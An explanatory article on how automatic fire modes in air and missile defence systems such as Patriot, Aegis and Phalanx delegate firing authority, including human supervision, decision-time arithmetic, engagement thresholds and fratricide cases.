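# Automatic engagement modes in air and missile defence: how firing authority is delegated, limited and supervised

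## What is an automatic engagement mode, and who supervises it?

Air and missile defence systems use radar and other sensors to find aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones, and shoot down the hostile ones before they strike. Many of these systems have an automatic mode, in which they fire at any target that meets set conditions unless a person stops them. Systems with an automatic mode often have a semi-automatic one too, in which they recommend targets but fire only when a person authorises it. Armed forces have fielded automatic modes since the 1970s and 1980s, mainly for attacks that are too fast or too large for a crew to approve each shot.

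The US Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that entered service in 1984, has both semi-automatic and automatic modes. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal account by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, crews first used automatic mode in combat during the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a launch when a Scud appears on the screen, but the system does not launch an interceptor if the operators freeze, disagree or are looking at something else. In automatic mode, the same inaction results in a launch.

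Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode changes the consequences of inattention, even though the radar, the missiles and the people stay the same. A distracted crew risks a leaker (a hostile weapon that gets past the defence) in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it risks a wrongful engagement, which means firing at something the defenders should not have fired at, such as an airliner. If the victims belong to the defenders' own or an allied force, this is called fratricide.

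### An engagement, step by step

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target, from the decision to fire until the weapon hits, misses or is aborted. In either mode, the machine does the earliest steps leading up to that decision. The radar detects an object, and the computer joins successive detections into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The crew and the computer then work from the track, which can be wrong. Electromagnetic interference can even produce a track where there is no object, as Hawley describes from the 2003 Iraq war.

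The next step is classification, which determines what kind of object has been detected. Identification is a separate step that determines whose it is. Classifying an object as a ballistic missile falling towards an air base nearly settles whose it is. Classifying it as an aircraft settles very little, since both sides fly jets and so do airlines. One aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because an aircraft with a broken set or a civilian aircraft without the military codes would also fail to reply.

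In Hawley's breakdown of the Patriot sequence, the radar and computer classify the object while people contribute outside information and context. They may know that a friendly flight is due back through the area, or that a neighbouring unit sees the same track differently. Operators can do this in automatic mode too, but the computer does not wait for them to finish.

Then comes the decision, which a crew makes inside limits that its superiors have set. Rules of engagement are the orders that lay down when, and against what, a unit may use force. Weapons control orders are a shorter code for the same purpose in air defence:

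- Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at tracks that it has identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything that it has not identified as friendly.

The change from weapons tight to weapons free matters most for unknown tracks, which the unit may shoot at only under weapons free.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator applies these limits to the track on the screen and decides whether to authorise the launch. In automatic mode, somebody has to turn the limits into settings beforehand. Those settings form the engagement threshold, which is the set of conditions, including any required level of confidence, that a track must meet before the system may fire by itself. People still exercise judgement, but they do so in advance and about kinds of track rather than a particular one.

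In either mode, a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor after launch. The command "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those as well, where the equipment permits. "Hold fire" is easily confused with "weapons hold", which is a standing restriction. The time a supervisor has to notice a wrong engagement and stop it is called the intervention time. For a gun, it ends when the rounds leave the barrel, because they cannot be recalled.

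Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode gave supervisors very few places to step in, though the sequence above seems to offer plenty. The mode was mostly all-or-none, with hardly any "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence the engagement logic while it ran.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon fires only after a person has acted. With a human *on the loop*, the system can fire by itself, but a person watches it and can halt it. With a human *out of the loop*, the system selects targets and fires, and nobody can intervene. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have terms for the first two that make clear what happens if the operator does nothing: under *management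 by consent* the machine acts only once the operator agrees, and under *management by exception* it acts unless the operator objects.

The same contrast has begun to appear outside air defence. The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the doctrine distinguishes current systems, in which a human initiates actions, from future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

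*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. The entry places the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop in practice, on the ground that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". This view has some merit. An off switch makes a person a supervisor only if there is time to reach it, and the label "on the loop" does not specify how much time there is. But the switch may be very useful on a system that leaves its crew a minute rather than two seconds. It seems better to keep the category and establish the intervention time for each system.

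"The supervisor" is also seldom one person, and the officer who can authorise firing may be a long way from the operator who might be able to stop it. A Patriot battery's crew answers to a tactical director at the battalion's command post, and the battalion answers to an Air Force authority that controls the airspace. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence. Hawley found similar restrictions still in place in 2017, but notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission.

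### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under US policy, a weapon that can fire without human intervention counts as autonomous even if a human supervises it and can stop it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

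A semi-autonomous system, by contrast, is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a general class or model of aircraft. Patriot is therefore working semi-autonomously when an operator authorises a shot at one track. If the operator instead sets it to fire at ballistic missiles in general, the operator has named only a class, and the computer selects the targets. The policy treats a system with both modes as autonomous, although it exempts many defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

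Other sources use these terms inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates full autonomy with "out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a contrasting category, which can suggest that they are not autonomous at all. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous", the Pentagon's term for weapons that wait for a human choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says that people routinely conflate these terms and warns that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

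Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, nonetheless call the American definition the "standard view" and find much the same idea at the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. They think it is too broad to be of much use by itself, because it includes missile interceptors that have existed for decades, as well as landmines. They also cite a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026, which adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Even this definition may include air defences because, as Lundgren and Wood observe, a weapon built only to hit objects can kill people when the debris falls on an inhabited area.

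### The main families of system

How much a supervisor can do depends mainly on the time available, which varies greatly between kinds of system. The figures below are rough estimates, mostly calculated by dividing detection distance by the speed of the incoming weapon. They are upper limits on decision time, because the interceptor also needs time to fly.

| Family | Example | Fires at | Rough time available |
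|---|---|---|---|
| Area missile defence | Patriot (US) | Aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles | Tens of seconds to a few minutes |
| Ship defence | Aegis (US) | Aircraft, anti-ship missiles | Half a minute to a few minutes |
| Close-in guns | Phalanx (US) | Missiles that outer defences missed; on land, also rockets and mortar shells | A few seconds |
| Rocket interceptors | Iron Dome (Israel) | Short-range rockets and shells | About 15 to 90 seconds |
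| Vehicle protection | Trophy (Israel) | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | Under a second to several seconds |
| Counter-drone weapons | Guns, jammers, lasers, interceptor drones | Small drones, long-range attack drones | Tens of seconds to several minutes |

An anti-ship missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second comes over a ship's radar horizon at perhaps 25 kilometres, which leaves a little over 80 seconds before impact. At three times that speed, it leaves under half a minute. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away, also travelling at 300 metres a second, hits in a third of a second, which is too fast for any crew to authorise a response. For vehicle protection, the human decision is therefore whether to switch the system on at all, given who is standing near the tank.

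These times are also for a single threat. In a saturation attack, the threats are too many or too close together for the defenders to handle one by one. If four missiles arrive together, defenders who would have had 80 seconds for one have an average of 20 seconds for each. Drones are slow enough that a single one gives defenders time to think, but they seldom come alone. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

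### Fixed rules and learned classification

Automatic modes also differ in how their software classifies the objects it tracks. In the older designs, engineers wrote the rules. For example, a rule might label a track a ballistic missile if it is descending steeply, faster than a certain speed, on a path that ends inside the defended area. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and clutter, where classification and identification mistakes are considerably more likely. Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

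In newer designs, engineers train a machine-learning model on examples, and the model learns its own criteria from them. This is attractive for counter-drone work because a small quadcopter and a large bird can look much alike on radar, and rules that separate them are hard to write. The trained model outputs a score, such as 0.93 for "drone", and somebody must choose the score at which the weapon may fire.

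Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, argued in an April 2026 paper that rule-based software and trained models fail differently. Patriot and Aegis run on fixed IF-THEN code, so the same input always produces the same output and engineers can trace an accident back to its cause. They can't do this with a trained model, which can also go badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data while still producing confident answers. The paper's example is a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on the landscapes of Germany or Russia.

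The group is arguing a case, but the mechanism is well known in machine learning and the distinction holds. It offers only limited reassurance, because fixed rules are also brittle, and an operator with ten seconds to act gets no help from an investigator's ability to reconstruct the fault months later. Traceable rules do help engineers correct the fault afterwards and be reasonably sure that they have done so.

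Most of the combat record of automatic air defence concerns rule-based systems such as Patriot. CSIS notes that learned target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but its paper describes this in drones that attack ground targets rather than in defences that shoot drones down.

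## How does firing authority pass to the machine when too many threats arrive?

Firing authority passes to the computer when an authorised person switches on the automatic mode. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when an attack leaves them little choice but to do so.

### How much time there is to decide

A crew's decision time is the time a threat takes to arrive, less the time the system needs to react and the time the interceptor needs to fly. As a formula:

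*t* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *r* − *d* / *u*

Here *D* is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, *v* is the threat's closing speed, *d* is the distance at which the interceptor must meet the threat, *u* is the interceptor's average speed, and *r* is the system's reaction time.

For a missile skimming the sea, the curve of the Earth limits *D*. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√*a* + √*h*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *h* the height of the missile, both in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water therefore detects a missile flying at 5 metres at about 27.6 kilometres.

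The table applies that distance to three speeds. It assumes a reaction time of 10 seconds, an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second and must meet the threat 5 kilometres out, and one operator who needs 15 seconds to judge each track. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular system.

| Threat | Closing speed | Time to impact | Judgements before impact | Time left after deductions | Judgements in time to fire |
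|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 6 | 60 seconds | 4 |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 31 seconds | 2 | 10 seconds | 0 |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | About 9 minutes | 36 | About 7 minutes | 29 |

If twelve subsonic missiles come over the horizon together, the operator can judge only six before impact, and only four of those judgements come early enough for an interceptor to be useful. Even a single supersonic missile is too fast for the operator, because ten seconds is not enough for one judgement. With drones, the operator first runs out of time at the thirtieth.

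Adding people therefore helps against drones but not against very fast missiles. Two operators can judge 58 drones in the time that one judges 29, if they don't pick the same tracks. Ten operators facing a supersonic missile still have ten seconds each, which is too little time for any of them to finish judging it. A fast missile's speed is enough to force a commander to delegate, while slow drones do so only when there are too many for the available people to handle.

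Fifteen seconds for one judgement is near the quick end of the range given in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from an MIT course. The slides give rough times for each step of a Patriot engagement. Detection, with information from other sensors, takes about 20 seconds. The officer in charge and an assistant then need 10 to 60 seconds to check the launch, the predicted impact point and the identity of the track. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds. The slides put the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at 3 to 4 minutes. If each judgement took a minute, as harder cases might, a crew that detected a volley of these missiles at launch would finish judging only two or three before the volley landed.

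Besides delegating firing authority, a force can try to detect the threat earlier. By the same horizon formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the sea-skimming missile from about 235 kilometres, which leaves 13 minutes. But such aircraft are expensive and can't be everywhere, so a ship or battery has to plan for times when it has only its own radar.

Refusing to delegate is also risky. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that defending against a large ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation. He warns of operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning they distrust the automation too much to give it the freedom the situation requires. In the example above, an operator who insists on checking all twelve missiles protects the ship from only four.

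### Patriot: logic from a different war

Patriot had an automatic mode before the Army had much use for one. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, and it had suited that system's purpose well. Once someone authorised engagement, Safeguard's computer fought the battle mostly by itself. A mistaken shot would have mattered less during a nuclear war, when, as Hawley puts it, "all bets are off".

Hawley says Patriot inherited this logic partly because it was conveniently available and partly because planners could imagine a Cold War attack too large for crews to handle shot by shot. Neither reason meant that the logic suited Patriot's job, and Hawley says the Army never looked critically at the differences between the two systems.

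Some in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred mode. Hawley worked on development studies for the system from the late 1970s until it was fielded in January 1984, and the early results suggested that automatic should not be preferred, at least against ordinary aircraft. In its first tactical guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed that. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ones, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews faced Iraqi Scuds. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step. Semi-automatic mode did not give crews enough help, so they switched to automatic. This was easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because there is little doubt about which side a real ballistic missile belongs to.

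According to Hawley, the Army left the Gulf War "very full of itself" about Patriot and came to rely on the automatic mode without good reason. It used less experienced crews and trained them less. It kept this policy despite anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft, which crews attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode, and despite a 1992 paper in which Hawley argued for caution. The war showed that Patriot could launch at Scuds in time, but its success in intercepting them was disputed. Bertuccelli's slides quote the MIT physicist Theodore Postol as putting the intercept rate at "possibly even 0%".

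Bertuccelli, writing a year after Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, asked why crews would keep using automatic mode when their radar was producing false targets. He suggested that it was partly because of how they weighed the two possible mistakes. Failing to stop a missile might kill thousands of people if it carried a chemical or biological warhead, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten, so a crew would rather fire at a doubtful track than let it through. He offered this as a conjecture, and it works only for military aircraft, because mistakenly shooting down an airliner could kill hundreds.

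Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly" all-or-none because crews could limit it in some ways. In 2003, some batteries were in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so crews could at least restrict it to a class of target. Bertuccelli lists "weapon control areas" among the items on the operator's display, which suggests that some limits also depended on location. But these limits were set beforehand. After the first shootdown in 2003, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, and the best way they could find to get one was to leave the system in automatic and put the launchers on standby. This stopped every launch, good or bad, until somebody brought the launchers back to ready.

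### Aegis: conditions that the crew writes

Aegis, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983, is the combat system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. According to the Navy's public fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can track more than 100 targets while it searches for others and guides missiles. One person spending 15 seconds on each of 100 tracks would need 25 minutes.

The fullest public account of how crews delegate to it is by Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by a former Pentagon official. Scharre visited the Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, and spoke to its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Aegis has four settings for engaging a track:

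- *Manual*: sailors work through the engagement themselves.
- *Semi-Auto*: the computer does part of the work of preparing the shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- *Auto SM*: the computer does more of that work, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves.
- *Auto-Special*: the computer fires at any threat that meets its conditions, unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode. Auto SM is semi-automatic, whatever its name suggests.

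A crew can use different settings for different tracks by writing *doctrine statements*, which tell the computer how to treat tracks that meet stated conditions. (In the armed forces, "doctrine" usually means written guidance for people, but here it is closer to a program.) A ship might apply Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give little warning, and Auto SM to aircraft, which are easier to misidentify and usually leave more time. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ship manuals, requires the manuals to cover how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. Crews can also write statements that assign identities to tracks automatically, so a weapons statement may act on an identity that no person has checked.

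Writing the statements starts months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission, the region and the intelligence, and recommends statements to the captain. They sort the statements into packages for ordinary conditions and for saturation. Galluch told Scharre that, after testing how his saturation statements overlapped, he would group them so that one button activated them all. When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew tests the statements again with the weapons disabled, to see whether any local traffic would trigger them.

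Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate that power, only in writing, to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat information centre during a watch. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of a destroyer. Scharre compares this with the first Patriot shootdown of 2003, in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision.

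Galluch had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active, because he thought manual control works well against one or two missiles. He still kept Auto-Special available because a watch of only ten or twelve people may have to control fighters, launch a helicopter and fight off small boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions, and they can miss something.

A person can halt fire in two ways. The Fire Inhibit Switch blocks voltage to the ship's weapons until someone turns its key to green, so nothing can launch before then, whatever the computer has selected. A separate command destroys a missile in flight. In a simulated engagement at Dahlgren, the manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered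 it turned to green, then turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In the last run, Galluch had the crew abort the missile after Auto-Special had launched it.

The officer in charge of the training gave this demonstration for a visitor, using one simulated track at a time. Auto-Special is meant for attacks with many tracks at once. The key disables all of the ship's weapons, so a captain who turned it to red to save one doubtful track during a saturation attack would also stop the ship from firing at the missiles actually attacking it. The command to destroy one of the ship's own missiles in flight is more selective, but someone first has to notice which of many is heading for the wrong target.

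Galluch counts conditions written in advance as human control, since the aim is that there should always be "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even if the captain made it earlier and for a kind of threat. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, disagree. They catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and concluded that the operator's role had moved from active control to passive supervision. They think it matters most that a person can understand and question the machine's choice at the moment of use. Bode and Watts want new international law on autonomous weapons, but they do identify a weakness in advance control, which is that a captain can foresee cruise missiles from a certain coast but not an aircraft that happens to fly like one. Aegis does at least let the people who will be on the ship decide what the computer may fire at, and change those decisions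 when they reach a different sea.

### Phalanx: the last mile

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the U.S. Navy first put on a ship in 1980. It defends against anti-ship missiles that have got past every other defence. According to the Navy's fact sheet, it is the only deployed close-in weapon that does its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment". Each mount has one radar to search and another to track.

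When the search radar detects an object, the computer evaluates whether its movement makes it a threat to the ship. If so, the tracking radar locks on and the gun turns toward the target. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire when the target comes within range. The tracking radar then follows both the bullets and the missile. The computer measures how far the bullets are passing from the missile and adjusts the aim to close the gap, which is called closed-loop correction. When the missile breaks up or no longer threatens the ship, the gun stops firing and the system searches for the next target. The gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version.

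*Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, explains that the gun also has a manual mode against air targets, in which the computer still finds the threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun. The gun has two control panels, one near the mount and one in the combat information centre. In automatic mode, the operator's main control is the manual override, or hold-fire control, which breaks off the engagement. If the operator took two seconds to notice a mistake and press it, the gun would already have fired 100 to 150 rounds.

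For decades, crews hoped not to need Phalanx. On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the intercept and reported no damage or injuries, but did not name the weapon used. Four unnamed officials told CNN, for *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that the Gravely had used Phalanx, for the first time since US ships began intercepting Houthi missiles in late 2023. Earlier intercepts had taken place at eight miles or more.

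Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a speed of about 1,100 kilometres an hour for this type of missile, or a little over 300 metres a second. At that speed, a missile eight miles away would reach the ship in about 42 seconds, and one a mile away in about five.

None of these accounts mentions which mode the gun was in. Automatic mode is the natural guess, because five seconds is too short for anybody to start assessing a new track, but an operator who had watched the missile all the way in could have been waiting for the computer's recommendation with a finger on the control. It is also unclear why the missile got so close. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed the use of Phalanx but would not say why the destroyer had not stopped the missile with its longer-range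 weapons, and rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. CENTCOM reported only one missile, so this was not saturation, but a single missile that gets through the outer defences can leave as little time to respond as a dozen at longer range.

### How the three compare

| | Patriot | Aegis | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who switches the mode on | The battery's crew, under orders from above | The captain, or the tactical action officer with written authority | Sailors at a control panel, under the captain's orders |
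| How finely people can limit it | Coarsely, for example to ballistic missiles | Finely, with separate conditions for each kind of threat | Coarsely; its design restricts it to close, fast air targets |
| What ends an engagement | Aborting the missile in flight; launchers on standby prevent new launches | Aborting the missile in flight; the key prevents new launches | The hold-fire control, but not for rounds already fired |
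| If outside communications fail | The computer can still fire, but the battery cannot ask permission or receive warnings | The ship can still fight under its captain, with fewer outside reports | The gun needs no help from the ship's other systems |

Coarse limits are tolerable for Phalanx because its short range means it can do harm only near the ship, and anything that flies fast and straight at a warship from a mile away is very probably an attack. Patriot's limits were about as coarse, but it can hit an aircraft many kilometres away that has nothing to do with the battle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight "are largely fixed" once a system is in the field. This fits Patriot, whose designers wrote the rules years before the crews used them. It fits Aegis less well, because the Navy built it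 so that crews can rewrite the conditions before each deployment.

Communications affect the three differently because the authority to fire sits in a different place in each. A warship carries its radar, missiles and captain together. The FAS guide to Phalanx notes that the gun can engage without help from other shipboard systems, so it may still be able to fire after damage inside the ship. For missile defence more broadly, the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes the Navy's principle as centralised planning and decentralised execution, in which senior commanders settle the plan beforehand and the ship acts on it without waiting for a new order.

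A Patriot battery depends much more on its links, because it has to ask the Air Force for permission to fire. If the link fails in semi-automatic mode, a crew that follows orders can't fire until someone restores the link or standing orders allow the crew to fire without asking. In automatic mode, the computer keeps firing at whatever meets its conditions, because the software doesn't need permission from headquarters. American military doctrine uses the term *autonomous operation* to describe an air defence unit, rather than its computer. It means that the unit has lost all contact with higher command and its commander takes over full responsibility for firing.

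Such a unit has lost the neighbours who might have warned it of an incoming missile, which is a reason to rely on the automatic mode. But it has also lost the people who might have told it that a track was a returning friendly aircraft, which is a reason to switch the mode off. The first reason is probably stronger for ballistic missiles, whose identity is seldom in doubt, and the second for aircraft.

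### Automatic fire against drones in Ukraine and the Gulf

Attack drones have given armed forces a new reason to consider automatic fire, and some of the equipment is already in service. The Navy's fact sheet says the current version of Phalanx can engage drones. NAVSEA, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships and combat systems, lists a land-based version for use against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. But being able to fire automatically at a drone doesn't show that a crew has done so in a particular war.

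The clearest example in Ukraine is an interceptor drone called Octopus. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, describes it as "designed to detect and destroy" Russian drones in flight without a person approving each intercept. This describes the drone's design, and the piece gives no count of intercepts made this way, no error rate, and no account of who switches the function on or how they stop it. According to the piece, full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine. Most systems there have an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to home in on a target at the end of the flight, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions.

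An engagement with a homing interceptor is automatic only if the system also chooses which object to attack. If a person picks out a Russian drone on the screen and sends an interceptor after it, the engagement is still semi-automatic, even though the interceptor may steer itself for the last few hundred metres. Homing is easily confused with automatic fire because both involve a drone flying itself into a target, and a maker can truthfully call either kind of product an autonomous interceptor.

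The Cipher Brief argues that requiring human approval during a saturation attack can lead to more military and civilian deaths than allowing a supervised system to fire "within fractions of a second". The claim about deaths may well be right, but the number of drones is a better argument for it than reaction time, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers only 750 metres while an operator spends 15 seconds on a judgement. Even the argument from numbers depends on how the drones are spread. Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, or about 170 a day. One operator could judge 170 tracks in about 43 minutes, and Ukraine has many crews. But if 60 of those drones converged on one power station, a single operator could judge only 29 in time to fire, so the station would need at least two more operators.

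Ukraine is short of these people. According to the same piece, its front-line units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and the defence minister wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield altogether. For Ukraine, automatic interception partly replaces crews it does not have, whereas the Navy built Phalanx for missiles that no crew could judge in time.

There is less evidence from the Gulf. The Cipher Brief reports that both sides in the American and Israeli war with Iran are using thousands of cheap semi-autonomous attack drones. These numbers put the same pressure on defenders, but the article does not specify which mode their guns and missiles were in when they fired back.

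The hold-fire control for Phalanx on a ship works through a cable, but a supervisor can call off an interceptor drone only by radio. The jamming that gives designers a reason to let the drone choose its own target can therefore also block the order to stop.

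## How is the threshold for automatic fire set?

A force has to decide when its people may switch to automatic mode and which criteria a track must meet before the system fires in that mode. The first decision depends on the whole situation, such as the kind of attack the force expects and how much friendly traffic is in the air. The second sets the engagement threshold, which applies to one track at a time. A force can be strict about either decision and lax about the other. For example, a captain might leave automatic mode off for months and then turn it on with very permissive settings, while a missile battery might stay in automatic mode all day with settings that let it fire only at ballistic missiles.

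### Who sets the conditions, and when

Commanders usually set the rules for when to switch modes, and crews make the switch. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the operators in a battery's control shelter chose automatic or semi-automatic mode by following standing procedures their unit had written before the battle.

Patriot's designers and crews both influenced the engagement threshold. The designers wrote software that scored each track, adding points for signs that it was friendly and subtracting them for signs that it was hostile. The signs included the track's origin, speed and IFF reply, whether it kept to a safe corridor, whether it was jamming and whether it had appeared suddenly. Every few seconds the computer used the total to label the track a friend, an assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Crews could not change the point values,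 which are classified, but they could choose between three complete sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war.

The commander of the theatre's air forces set the rules of engagement, the weapons control orders and the airspace plan. A later manual, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), required the commander's staff to develop these quickly for each theatre to reduce the risk of fratricide. The Patriot battalion then entered the zones, corridors and defended places into its computer and sent them to its batteries. During battle, crews could turn zones on and off, change to another set of points, or stop counting jamming as a sign of hostility.

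Weapons control orders determined which tracks were eligible for automatic fire. In a weapons-tight zone, only tracks labelled "hostile" were eligible. In a weapons-free zone, those labelled "unknown" were too, and in a weapons-hold zone, none were. An officer who changed a zone from tight to free therefore greatly lowered the threshold for automatic fire without any new information about the tracks. A track also had to threaten something on the battery's list of defended places. The battery had to add itself to this list, or the computer would not count it as worth defending.

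A valid IFF reply in the encrypted military mode automatically made a track a "true friend", even if an operator had labelled it hostile. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual that covers shoulder-fired missile teams, a wrong reply or none at all means only that the target's identity is unknown. But in a weapons-free zone, an unknown identity was enough for Patriot's computer to fire automatically.

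### The usual limits

Most engagement thresholds combine several limits. Each limit protects some traffic, but it can also fail to protect a friendly aircraft or stop the system from firing at a hostile weapon.

| Limit | What it protects | What the system may still wrongly fire at | What it may wrongly spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Traffic outside the zone | A friendly aircraft that strays into the zone | An attacker using the safe corridor |
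| Height | Airliners at cruising height, if the ceiling is low | Helicopters, and airliners landing or taking off | A missile that stays high until its final dive |
| Speed and heading | Slow or departing aircraft | A jet hurrying back to its own base | A slow drone, or a missile on an indirect route |
| Target class | All aircraft, if the class is ballistic missiles | An aircraft that the software misclassifies | A missile that the software takes for an aircraft |
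| Failed IFF reply | Friendly aircraft with working equipment | Aircraft with broken sets or without military codes | An enemy who can imitate a valid reply |
| Time period | Everything that flies outside the period | A friendly aircraft that is running late | An attack that comes early or late |
| Number of shots | Any track that appears after the last permitted shot | The first few wrong targets | The rest of a large attack |

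An area limit works best if the force also keeps its own aircraft out of the area. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), a research agency for the US Congress, describes missile engagement zones, which are strips of sky that friendly aircraft may cross only through undefended corridors. Missile crews can treat anything else in the strip as hostile. The report notes that an enemy who watches friendly flights will soon find the corridors, so commanders have to move them often. Each move endangers any pilot who has not heard about it.

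Limits by target class depend on what the sensors can distinguish. For example, a radar can recognise a type of jet engine by how its spinning blades alter the echo, but different aircraft can have the same type of engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do.

A limit on the number of shots caps the harm from a repeated fault, but it doesn't make any single engagement more accurate, and in a real raid it leaves the defence idle after the last permitted shot. Time limits serve a similar purpose, because traffic and threats change. Department of Defense policy requires a system to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The law of war is also relevant to these limits.

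### Weighing the two mistakes

The engagement threshold has to balance wrongful engagements against threats that get through. Misidentification can cause both. In January 2024, a drone killed US troops at the Tower 22 base. According to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the defenders may have thought it was a returning American drone.

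Rules of engagement depend partly on comparing the consequences of these mistakes, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains in *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of its 1993 report. To express this comparison as a rule, let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *W* the harm from a wrongful engagement and *L* the harm from a leaker.

- If the system fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*.
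- If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *L*.

Firing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If wrongly firing would do as much harm as wrongly holding fire, the system should fire when the track is more likely than not to be hostile. If the track may be a missile that would kill 1,000 people or a friendly aircraft with a crew of ten, the threshold falls to about a 1 per cent probability that it is hostile. If it may be a drone that would kill two people or an airliner carrying 200, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent.

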